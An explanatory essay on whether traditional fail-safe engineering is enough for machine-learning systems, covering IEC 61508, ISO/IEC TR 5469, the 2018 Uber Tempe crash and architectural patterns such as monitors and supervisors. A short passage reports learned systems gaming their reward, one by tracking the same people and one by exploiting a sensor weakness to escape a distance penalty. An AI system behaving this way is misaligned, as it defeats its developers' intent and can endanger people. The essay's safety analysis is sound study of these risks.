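# Whether traditional fail-safe design is enough for AI-enabled systems

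## What fail-safe design is and what it assumes

Fail-safe design is the practice of building a machine so that a breakdown leaves it in a harmless condition. For example, a railway signal drops to "stop" if its cable snaps, and a lift wedges itself against its guide rails if its hoist cables break. Both examples come from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lecture notes, *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006). In each case, the designer has decided in advance what the breakdown will lead to but has not made it less likely.

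Engineers now put machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from examples, into equipment that can injure people, such as automated vehicles and factory robots. Whether traditional fail-safe design still protects people from this equipment depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to see in devices simple enough to understand completely.

### Three old devices

The AI Safety Book's *Safe Design Principles* describes an electrical fuse as a segment of wire in a circuit that melts when the current through it gets too high. If the insulation inside a toaster wears away and two bare conductors touch, the current jumps far above its normal value and heats everything it flows through. The fuse wire melts first because its maker chose it for that. This breaks the circuit and stops the current, so the toaster shuts off before the wiring in the wall gets hot enough to start a fire.

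A dead man's switch on a train is a handle that the driver has to keep holding. If the driver falls asleep or faints and lets go, the handle springs back and the brakes go on. The brakes themselves can work the same way. In Leveson's example, air pressure holds them in the "off" position, so they go on if a pipe bursts.

A spring holds a steam boiler's safety valve shut. When the steam pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens and releases steam until the pressure drops and the spring closes it again. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) classes both the valve and the dead man's handle as "negative feedback" mechanisms, which cause a self-shutdown when a device fails or its operator loses control. The valve fits this definition less well, because the boiler can keep making steam at a pressure its shell can bear.

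None of these devices depends on diagnosing the fault. The fuse melts in the same way whether the cause is worn insulation, a spilled drink or a manufacturing defect. Leveson calls safeguards passive if they keep a machine safe by their presence and themselves fail into safe states. An active safeguard, such as a computer program that checks another program's output, has to detect a hazard and then correct it. This is less reliable than relying on physical principles, as passive safeguards do, but passive safeguards restrict the designer more and are not always feasible.

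Whether a broken safeguard fails safely can depend on how it breaks. A fuse wire that corrodes through opens the circuit, which is only a nuisance. A safety valve whose spring snaps lets the steam out, but one that has rusted onto its seat stays shut, and the boiler can burst.

In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that writers on automated cars used "fail-safe" in overlapping and sometimes contradictory ways. They proposed that a system is fail-safe *for a particular combination of faults* if, when those faults occur, it stops its specified function and goes to a well-defined condition that keeps it safe. (They call a system fail-operational if it carries on at full performance and fail-degraded if it carries on at reduced performance.) They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which similarly calls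 a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. A system with 20 distinct possible faults has $2^{20}$ combinations, a little over a million, and if the designers have left even one uncovered, they cannot claim that the system as a whole is fail-safe.

### Fault, failure and safe state

The vocabulary comes mostly from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on safety-related control systems working correctly. In a guide to the standard, the IEC (2004) contrasts two ways to protect an electric motor from overheating. A temperature sensor that cuts the power is an example of functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, because nothing has to operate for it to work.

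ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on artificial intelligence and functional safety, adopts many of the standard's definitions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition of the report. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the first edition of the standard's own volume of definitions, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to do what it has to do, and a failure as the end of that ability. A fault can exist for years before a failure occurs, and a design fault may never cause one if the circumstances that would expose it never arise.

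*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, defines failure more broadly, to include operation "in any way other than as required". Under this definition, a component that keeps running but does the wrong thing has failed. However, this can be judged only if someone has written down what the component was required to do.

The IEC classifies failures by cause. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a given relay will wear out, but the failure rate across many relays is predictable with reasonable accuracy. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, such as a mistake in the design, specification or operating procedures, and only changing the design or procedure eliminates it. Replacing the part with an identical one does not help, because the new part has the same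 mistake. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. According to TR 5469, functional safety focused on random hardware failures until engineers began to implement safety functions in software, and then its focus shifted.

A safety function is meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event. The IEC's 2004 guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts for cleaning. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The designers also assign the function a safety integrity level of 2, on a scale from 1 to 4 for how dependably it must work. The description is short, and someone could check the required behaviour with a ruler and a stopwatch.

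Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. They also cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's warning that the safe state is a property of the controlled object, not of the computer controlling it. A computer that shuts itself down correctly in a car doing 120 km/h has not made the car safe. The IEC's 1997 draft similarly notes that a safe state sometimes exists only while something continues to control the equipment.

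The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 deliberately leaves out the concept of fail-safe design, because the concept may be of value where failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low, while the standard has to cover systems of every complexity. Its example of a low-complexity system is a few limit switches that cut the power to a motor, perhaps through relays. The second edition (2010) still "does not explicitly use the concept of fail safe", but it accepts fail-safe designs that meet its other requirements. That edition is still current, and its successor is due in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Doubts about how widely fail-safe design applies therefore predate concerns about AI and came from people thinking about ordinary electronics.

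### Four strategies and an order of preference

Fail-safe design is one of several approaches to safety. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looked for a machine learning counterpart to each category.

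Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen cannot burn the way a hydrogen airship can, so it needs no equipment to keep its gas from igniting. For machine learning, Varshney proposes using models that people can understand, so that they can find and remove anything the model has learned by accident, and excluding inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome. These measures may reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

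Safety reserves are spare strength. Engineers who design a bridge with a safety factor of 2 must show by calculation that it can bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Hansson says these factors are meant to absorb heavier loads than foreseen, worse materials, imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Varshney's version is a limit on how far a model may fall short of the best possible one under uncertainty about the data.

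Varshney's "safe fail" category includes fuses, dead man's switches and boiler valves. The equivalent in machine learning is a model that declines to answer when it is unsure and leaves the case to a person. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add that the person needs time to respond. When a system acts within milliseconds, only something like a dead man's switch, which stops the operation, is useful.

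Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core of the machine, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney also includes software that guides inexperienced users away from mistakes in setting up a model, and publishing code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards.

Writers use "fail-safe" in different ways. Stolte and colleagues report that Möller and Hansson use it for a system "designed not to fail", and use "safe fail" for one that behaves safely after it has failed. Most engineers call that second property fail-safe, which is also the term's meaning in the definitions above. The division into four has also changed. Hansson's 2006 list had four entries too, but it included negative feedback and multiple independent barriers instead of the later list's safe fail and procedural safeguards.

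IEC 61508 adds an order of preference, which TR 5469 gives as three steps: first inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the people who use the product. Functional safety belongs to the second step, as does a fuse. A designer should use a protective device only after asking whether the hazard needs to be there. TR 5469 covers only the second step and offers no method for using AI in the other two.

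Hansson uses a thought experiment to argue for safeguards even when the calculated risk is tiny. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and the analysis shows that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. Decision theorists call a situation one of risk when the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and one of uncertainty when they are not. Engineers always face some of both. Good safeguards help with uncertainty because they work against causes that nobody thought to include in the analysis.

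A fuse protects against causes its designer did not foresee because they all produce the same effect, too much current. An important limit of this approach is that the designer must know which effect to guard against.

### How a learned component gets its behaviour

A learned component comes about quite differently from a valve or an ordinary program. For an ordinary program somebody writes rules, such as "if the cover is up, cut the power". To make a component that spots pedestrians, developers instead collect pictures and have people mark the ones with a pedestrian in them. In Varshney's notation these are $m$ training samples $(x_i, y_i)$, each a picture with its correct label. The developers pick a large family of functions $h$ that turn pictures into labels, and a loss function $L$ that puts a number on how wrong an answer is. A computer then searches the family for a function with a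 low average loss on the samples,

$$\text{average loss of } h = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}.$$

No one writes a rule about pedestrians. $h$ can pick up any regularity in the samples that lowers the average, including quirks of how the samples were collected that have nothing to do with people on roads. Where there are no samples, the average does not show whether $h$ is right, and the output of $h$ depends on the family of functions the developers chose. The data take the place of a specification, which is why TR 5469 describes such functions as less "specification-driven" than other software. Gaps in the data leave gaps in what the component has learned, and these may not look like a defect in any part.

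### Five conditions

All this makes it possible to state what fail-safe design needs. It is enough to make a system safe only if:

1. people can say in advance what counts as a failure;
2. a safe state exists and the machine can reach it in time;
3. something detects the failure in time;
4. the safeguard does not fail together with the thing it guards, or because of it;
5. engineers can estimate the rate of dangerous failure that remains.

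Leveson's notes support much of this list. According to them, fail-safe design requires a safe state and a warning early enough to act on before the loss, and monitors should be independent of what they monitor. The requirement for an estimate differs from the others because a machine could be safe without one, but nobody could show that it was.

The fuse meets all five. Failure means more than the rated current for longer than the wiring can stand, so the electrician does not have to foresee the worn insulation. With more complicated equipment, the definition of failure can itself be wrong. The IEC's 2004 guide lists incorrect specifications and omitted safety requirements among the sources of dangerous failure.

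A fuse contains a wire sized to melt and cut the power before the wall wiring overheats. The safe state is therefore a dead circuit, which is fine when the circuit powers a toaster. The same fuse would melt just as promptly in the supply to a ventilator keeping a patient alive, where losing power would be the hazard.

A fuse needs no separate detection step because the dangerous current itself melts the wire, so there is no sensor that can drift or message that can be lost. Leveson warns that where designers cannot arrange a passive change to a safe state, the hazard detectors must be of "ultra-high reliability". Designers may then add equipment that tests the detector periodically and a monitor that checks whether the tests are still running, but each addition slightly lowers the odds that the whole system works when needed.

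The fuse seems the most independent of these safeguards. It needs no power supply of its own, and the fault it guards against drives it. The dead man's handle is more exposed because a driver who collapses on top of it can hold it down, so the event it guards against also disables it. The IEC uses the term common cause failure when the same events make two or more separate channels fail at once. Leveson points out that with monitors, the shared cause can be a wrong assumption held by the designers of both the monitor and the device. The monitor's check can also corrupt the information it has to read.

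Manufacturers can measure the remaining rate for fuses because fuses are simple, alike and plentiful. They can overload a sample from each batch and count the ones that fail to melt in time. The IEC considers the rates of such physical failures predictable. In the 2010 edition of its standard, it concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and it lets engineers claim the target figure for a safety function if they have met all the standard's requirements. For ordinary software, then, engineers already rely on a disciplined process instead of a measurement. The most ambitious target the standard allows for a single system is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours for a system in constant use. Fuses are also subject to systematic failures. A householder can fit a 13-amp fuse where a 3-amp one belongs, and no batch test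 will show it, but anyone can read the rating printed on the fuse and correct the mistake.

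## How machine-learned components fail without a fault

For a fuse, "more than the rated current" defines in advance everything that counts as a circuit failure. An equivalent definition for a component that finds pedestrians in camera images would state which outputs are wrong for which images, but nobody has written one that covers every image. The first of the five conditions is therefore in doubt, and the component can do harm even when every part of it works as its makers intended.

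ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, mostly excludes harm that occurs without a fault. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, quote its definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". They want the definition to also cover some harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a driver stops monitoring the steering because the automation seems smarter than it is.

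Another road vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It centres on functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in a system's specification or abilities that can cause harm even when no part is faulty. For example, a car may hit something because its camera cannot see far in fog, even though the camera's performance matches its data sheet. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, note that the standard also attributes unintended outputs from learned components to performance limitations.

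### A missed pedestrian and no broken part

Engineers often search a design for dangerous faults with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They list each way every part can fail and trace how that would affect the whole machine. For the rotating blade under a hinged cover, the list would include a stuck cover switch, which would leave the blade turning while a worker cleans it. The engineers might then add a second switch.

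A pedestrian detector has a camera, a cable, a processor, memory, a program that runs the neural network, and the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A cracked lens blurs the picture, a loose cable cuts it off, and a bad memory cell changes a weight. The safety analysis should cover all of these faults.

Suppose that a person in a wheelchair crosses the road and the detector misses them. An inspector would pass every part, because the lens is clean, the cable delivers the picture, the processor calculates correctly, and each weight has the value that training gave it. However, hardly any of the training pictures showed a wheelchair. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 uses the example of a wheelchair user to show how hard it is to define every case of "detect all pedestrians".

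The analysts could add the line "detector misses a person", but they would have no broken part to enter as the cause. TR 5469 suggests also applying FMEA to the training process, to find sources of bias and limitation. This could reveal the missing pictures if somebody on the team thinks of wheelchairs. An FMEA of the training process gives less assurance than an FMEA of parts, because analysts can check that a parts list is complete, but they have no complete list of what may appear on a road.

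### How the failures come about

TR 5469 points out that training data stand in for a written specification, so developers cannot trace one aspect of a learned component's behaviour to one statement. If the blade's motor still runs with the cover up by 8 mm, an engineer can point to the requirement that the motor lose power at 5 mm. For the missed wheelchair user, the engineer has only a large collection of pictures. A vague specification can also make it unclear what level of safety is tolerable, because the definition of the safety function depends on the specification.

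Some person detectors have precise specifications. TR 5469 cites IEC 61496, a standard for protective sensors on machinery, which breaks person detection into functions that engineers can trace. For example, a certain number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. This approach works whether or not the software uses AI.

Learned components also make it hard to keep safeguards separate. Engineers normally give each hazard its own safeguard and design the safeguards not to interfere with each other, so that they can test each one alone. With a learned component, the safeguard is often more training data, and data added to reduce one risk can change how the component handles another. For example, a crude detector might divide an object's height by its width and report a pedestrian if the ratio exceeds a threshold set in training. Standing adults score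 about 3 and dustbins about 1.5, so training puts the threshold near 2. The developers then add many pictures of wheelchair users, who score about 1.3. Training lowers the threshold to 1.2, and the detector now reports every dustbin as a pedestrian, so the car brakes hard for a dustbin and is hit from behind.

A real network has millions of weights, which give it more ways to tell a wheelchair from a dustbin. Retraining it on new pictures can change any of those weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights what else the network will now do differently. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

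Gaps in the training data are the most obvious problem, but TR 5469 adds that a component may also learn imperfectly from the data it has. It tends to learn rare cases worst because training minimises the average loss. If 1 picture in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user and each wrong answer has a loss of 1, missing every wheelchair user adds only 0.0001 to a detector's average loss, and a tiny improvement on standing adults outweighs that. Salay and colleagues note that safety-critical cases are often rare. Developers can overrepresent rare, high-impact events in the training data, but only events they have thought of.

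Testing also reveals less about learned components than about ordinary software. The program that stops the blade has one branch for "cover up" and another for "cover down", so a tester can see from the code that both cases need testing. A neural network has no such branches, so a tester can't see from its code that wheelchairs have been left out. For this reason, TR 5469 describes many existing test techniques as inefficient or ineffective for learned components.

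A component can also go wrong when its surroundings change and its inputs stop resembling the training data, which is called data drift. This can happen when the seasons change, or when a technician replaces a sensor with a new model that has a different bias voltage, even if the new sensor works perfectly.

In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that determines how close a worker may safely come to a machine, which is later made to run faster. Suppose the machine's arm moves at 1 m/s and takes half a second to stop after a command, travelling at most 0.5 metres in that time. A worker 0.8 metres away is out of reach. At 2 m/s, with the same stopping time, the arm could travel up to 1 metre, so it should now stop at the same sensor reading, but the unchanged model still classifies that reading as safe.

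Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can also alter the output. Suppose that a detector's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Someone who knows the weights can raise each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ if its weight is positive, and lower it by the same amount if its weight is negative. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and it rises by

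$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|).$$

With a million pixels, weights of size 0.001 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the score rises by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but it helps explain how they can withstand random noise and still give very different answers after carefully chosen changes. Researchers have produced this effect by putting stickers on physical objects. According to TR 5469, such inputs make a model compute an incorrect output "without causing malfunctions at the software level".

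Finally, a component that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward may find a way to score well on that reward, the only measure its developers specified, while defeating its purpose. In an example from TR 5469, a system sweeps a camera over an area and earns a reward for detecting people. It can score highly by following the same people, and so miss a critical event elsewhere. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that avoids its penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance.

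### Random hardware errors

Classical design works best against random hardware failures, but these threaten neural networks less than one might expect. TR 5469 cites research showing that deep networks have low vulnerability to soft errors, in which a disturbance flips a bit in memory without damaging the chip. This is probably because the output depends on many weights, so a small change to one of them has little effect.

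The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which can swamp every other term. Engineers can find the vulnerable places by deliberately altering individual weights. TR 5469 also warns that hardware failures may shift a model's output appreciably and that reliable hardware is as important as in other systems. This warning is consistent with most errors being harmless if a few are serious. Error-detecting codes, a classical remedy, work as well for stored weights as for any other numbers, but they can't detect a wrong answer that comes from correct arithmetic.

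### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had Uber's experimental driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

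| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
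| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

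Radar detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Investigators found no mechanical defects that could have affected the car's performance.

Again no part had broken, but the system mislabeled the woman throughout and never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the design, which did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

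The changing labels made matters worse. The system predicted an object's path from its label and past positions, but it disregarded the past positions whenever the label changed. Although the woman was walking across the road, the system usually treated her as stationary after each change. When a label of "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Uber had designed the tracking to work this way.

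At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could still have stopped in time. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, and based on the recorded speeds, it was about 50 metres from the point of impact.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22. Immediate full braking would have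 stopped the car just short of the woman or, if the brakes took a moment to respond, made the impact much slower.

When that one second was up, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, which was also the intended behaviour.

Volvo's own emergency braking worked but was switched off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

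The operator was the remaining safeguard. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, and described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

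About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the operator had received an alert that the driving system was disengaging and had taken control three seconds later. A person could serve as a fallback when a warning came in time, but in the crash the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's later changes also suggest that the problem was in the design. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also ended action suppression, left Volvo's braking system on and put a second person in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

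The crash is weaker evidence about machine learning than it may appear. Developers commonly use learned components to label objects, and such components do make errors like the unstable labels. But people decided to discard the history, suppress the braking and disable the Volvo system, and they could have reviewed those decisions on paper.

### Whether anyone can specify a pedestrian

A better specification would have helped at Tempe, but Salay and colleagues doubt that a complete one is possible for every perception task. They build on Spanfelner and colleagues, who pointed out that ISO 26262 assumes developers fully specify a component's behaviour and can check each stage of the design against its specification. A training set cannot serve as that specification because it is necessarily incomplete.

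More data would narrow that gap, but recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". A car that drives among people has to recognise human categories, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only partly, so examples are needed too. For instance, defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves out wheelchair users and doesn't settle whether a child on a scooter counts. Even if everyone agreed on those cases, someone would still have to define "person" in terms of pixels.

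If this is right, machine learning may be the only way to build some of these functions. Salay and colleagues would allow the standard to require conventional programming wherever developers can fully specify a task, and would relax the requirement for complete specifications elsewhere. Partial specifications would still be useful. For example, if pedestrians must be less than 9 feet tall, developers can filter out any taller detection.

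The argument only partly undermines the first condition. People cannot write a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian, but they can usually tell whether a picture shows one, which is how they label training data. They can therefore recognise failures afterwards and count them in a test, but they have no complete rule that a machine could use to detect failures as they happen on the road.

Engineers can also sometimes avoid using the category. A rule against hitting any large object in the car's path, or moving into it, works without a definition of a pedestrian, just as a fuse works without a list of the causes of short circuits. But this rule would bring back the false alarms that led Uber to suppress braking.

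### Ordinary software fails by design too

Salay and colleagues also argue that little of this is new. They accept that machine learning has faults of its own, such as flaws in the training set or in the layout of a network. But they say these faults can only raise the error rate, which means that the component gives an incorrect output for some input. Most ordinary software fails in the same way, so they conclude that the existing recommendations for failure analysis apply. They even attribute the gaming of rewards to a fault in the reward function. On this view, the missing wheelchair pictures are a design mistake like any other, and learned software differs from ordinary software only in degree. The deliberate design decisions behind the Tempe crash support this view.

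When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, there is usually a mistake in the code or the specification that a programmer can look for and correct. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that a learned component can give wrong outputs even if its developers followed a reliable process throughout, because it generalises from a finite set of examples. Salay and colleagues say that designers must assume such a component will fail periodically.

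In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) argues that the standard methods of verification mostly suit AI software based on symbolic techniques, such as automated logical reasoning, but not software based on machine learning. The techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle a "black box" whose internal workings are not open to analysis.

A recent case shows that repairs to automated vehicles can be hard to confirm. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 driverless cars run by Waymo, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Because of a defect, the cars could slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and then pass it anyway. Waymo said it had finished updating the software on all affected cars in November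 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that.

Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*. The company says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA is still examining the causes. The basic traffic rule is easy to write down, so the incidents don't obviously stem from a category that can't be specified. The cause may be a learned component, but it may also be a mistake in ordinary code, which can survive an attempted repair too.

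TR 5469 accepts that engineers can analyse and verify some models' learned parameters after training, and then treat those models under existing standards. They could do this by hand for a model that uses two weights to estimate a motor's temperature from its current and speed. Its errors would be familiar design errors. A network with millions of weights may differ only in degree, but the difference is large enough that engineers cannot rely on finding the mistake, correcting it and testing only the correction.

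## What ISO and IEC guidance says about AI in safety functions

Engineers have had few rules for using AI in safety functions. When ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and some forbade it, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the report. IEC 61508, for instance, advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 or higher, though that advice was under review when TR 5469 appeared.

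ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI wrote TR 5469 to help developers in the meantime. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. But Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders take even such documents as a guide to how the profession views its own practice. A manufacturer that ignored TR 5469 might have to justify that decision after an accident.

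TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The subcommittee sorts uses of AI along two axes. One is the usage level, which depends on how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
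|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network's output stops a robot |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for signs of a worn sensor |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool calculates the threshold at which a guard trips |
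| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A tool helps design a warning display that a worker acts on |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A scheduler changes how often a robot meets people |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A program forecasts orders for spare parts |

These levels leave room for judgement. A diagnostic network at Level A2 may be the only way to detect a failed sensor or just one of many checks, and the subcommittee notes that the evaluation can change accordingly.

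The other axis is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers know how to check the AI. They can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, the standards are not enough and engineers cannot identify such methods. One system can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

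The two axes combine as follows.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus requirements chosen for the case | No sufficient methods known in January 2024 |
| Level D | Existing concepts | Existing concepts | Existing concepts |

A developer with a Class III component therefore has to move it to Level D, leave it out, or find methods that would make it Class II. The class depends on the state of engineering as much as on the component, so an unchanged component could move from Class III to Class II if somebody worked out how to check it.

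TR 5469 is not entirely consistent about these limits. A footnote to its table restricts Levels A1 to C to AI that does all its learning before release, but the text elsewhere only advises developers to consider self-changing systems "very carefully" at those levels. Another clause mentions statistical evidence as part of the justification for Class III technology, although the table lists no sufficient methods for that class outside Level D.

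### A hoist, a robot and an optimiser

Suppose an engineer programs a hoist's controller to set the brake current, in amps, to 2 times the speed in metres per second plus 0.5 times the load in tonnes. At 3 m/s with a load of 4 tonnes, the brake gets 8 amps. The engineer chose the factors 2 and 0.5 by hand from the mechanics of the hoist, and a colleague can check them. If this controller is part of a safety function, it is Class I at Level A1, and IEC 61508 applies to it as to any other control software. The formula counts as AI because TR 5469 includes linear functions among its AI models and uses a definition of "model" that covers almost any mathematical representation of a thing or process.

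The subcommittee works through the example of a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send pictures to a neural network, which estimates the distance to each point. Ordinary software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view and checks it for a safety violation, such as something standing too close. If it finds one, it sends a stop command to the motor. The network is at Level A1 because the robot stops, or fails to stop, without a person deciding. The subcommittee puts the network in Class II.

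To justify that class, developers divide the AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and producing outputs. For each stage, they choose the desired properties, break these down into topics, and look for methods and acceptance criteria for each topic. For verifiability, one property of the robot's network, they define the correct output for a given input, set targets for single pixels and whole images, and decide in advance what will count as enough testing. They then need to argue that a system meeting the criteria for all three stages has a tolerable risk.

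A network that stopped the robot when it recognised a *person* would also be at Level A1, but its class is harder to settle. The robot can stop for a close object without identifying it, and someone can check the distance with a tape measure. In a second example, the subcommittee assigns a car's camera network to Class II, even though the properties to address include "How to specify pedestrian appearance in an image?" Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can answer that question completely. The car analysis covers how to specify the data and their labels, and suggests, for example, curating the data by hand. This shows that relevant methods exist, but the definition of Class II also requires them to reduce the risk enough.

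Now suppose another program in the warehouse learns which routes get goods to the packers fastest. It runs on its own computer and cannot write to the safety controller's memory. This looks like Level D, where any class of technology is acceptable and the program may keep learning in service.

But the optimiser also sets the robot's route. Suppose the robot needs its protective stop once a day, and the stop fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. At 250 working days a year, that is one failure every 40 years on average. If the optimiser switches to a shorter route past the canteen and the robot then needs the stop 20 times a day, the average becomes one failure every two years, even though the safety function hasn't changed.

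TR 5469 gives as an example of Level C an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. If the optimiser is Class III, there are no sufficient methods for assuring its safety at that level. Its designers can return it to Level D only by controlling both its behaviour and its access to other software. For example, they could bar the robot from certain aisles with a rule that the optimiser cannot change, and design the stop for the heaviest demand that any remaining route could produce.

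### Three architectural patterns

TR 5469 also describes three ways to arrange a system around a learned component, and notes that they can be used together or that one can be enough.

In the pattern closest to classical fail-safe design, a back-up built without AI takes over when a monitor detects danger. The back-up can be a simpler controller or just a power-off. Unlike a fuse, this design works only if the monitor detects the danger and the back-up can still bring the machine to a safe state. The subcommittee warns that classifiers often "fail silently", and the machine's inertia may prevent the back-up from reaching a safe state.

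A supervisor instead leaves the learned component in control but limits its outputs to a range judged safe. Someone must be able to determine that range for each situation, and it must leave the component enough room to be useful. If the limits are too simple, the component ends up behaving like the supervisor, and the supervisor alone would work as well. The subcommittee considers this approach infeasible for some systems, such as those that make highly complex decisions.

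The supervisor can also be a person, but this can add risks. In one example, an automated car is going slowly because of black ice, and the driver, who does not know about the ice, does not understand why and takes over.

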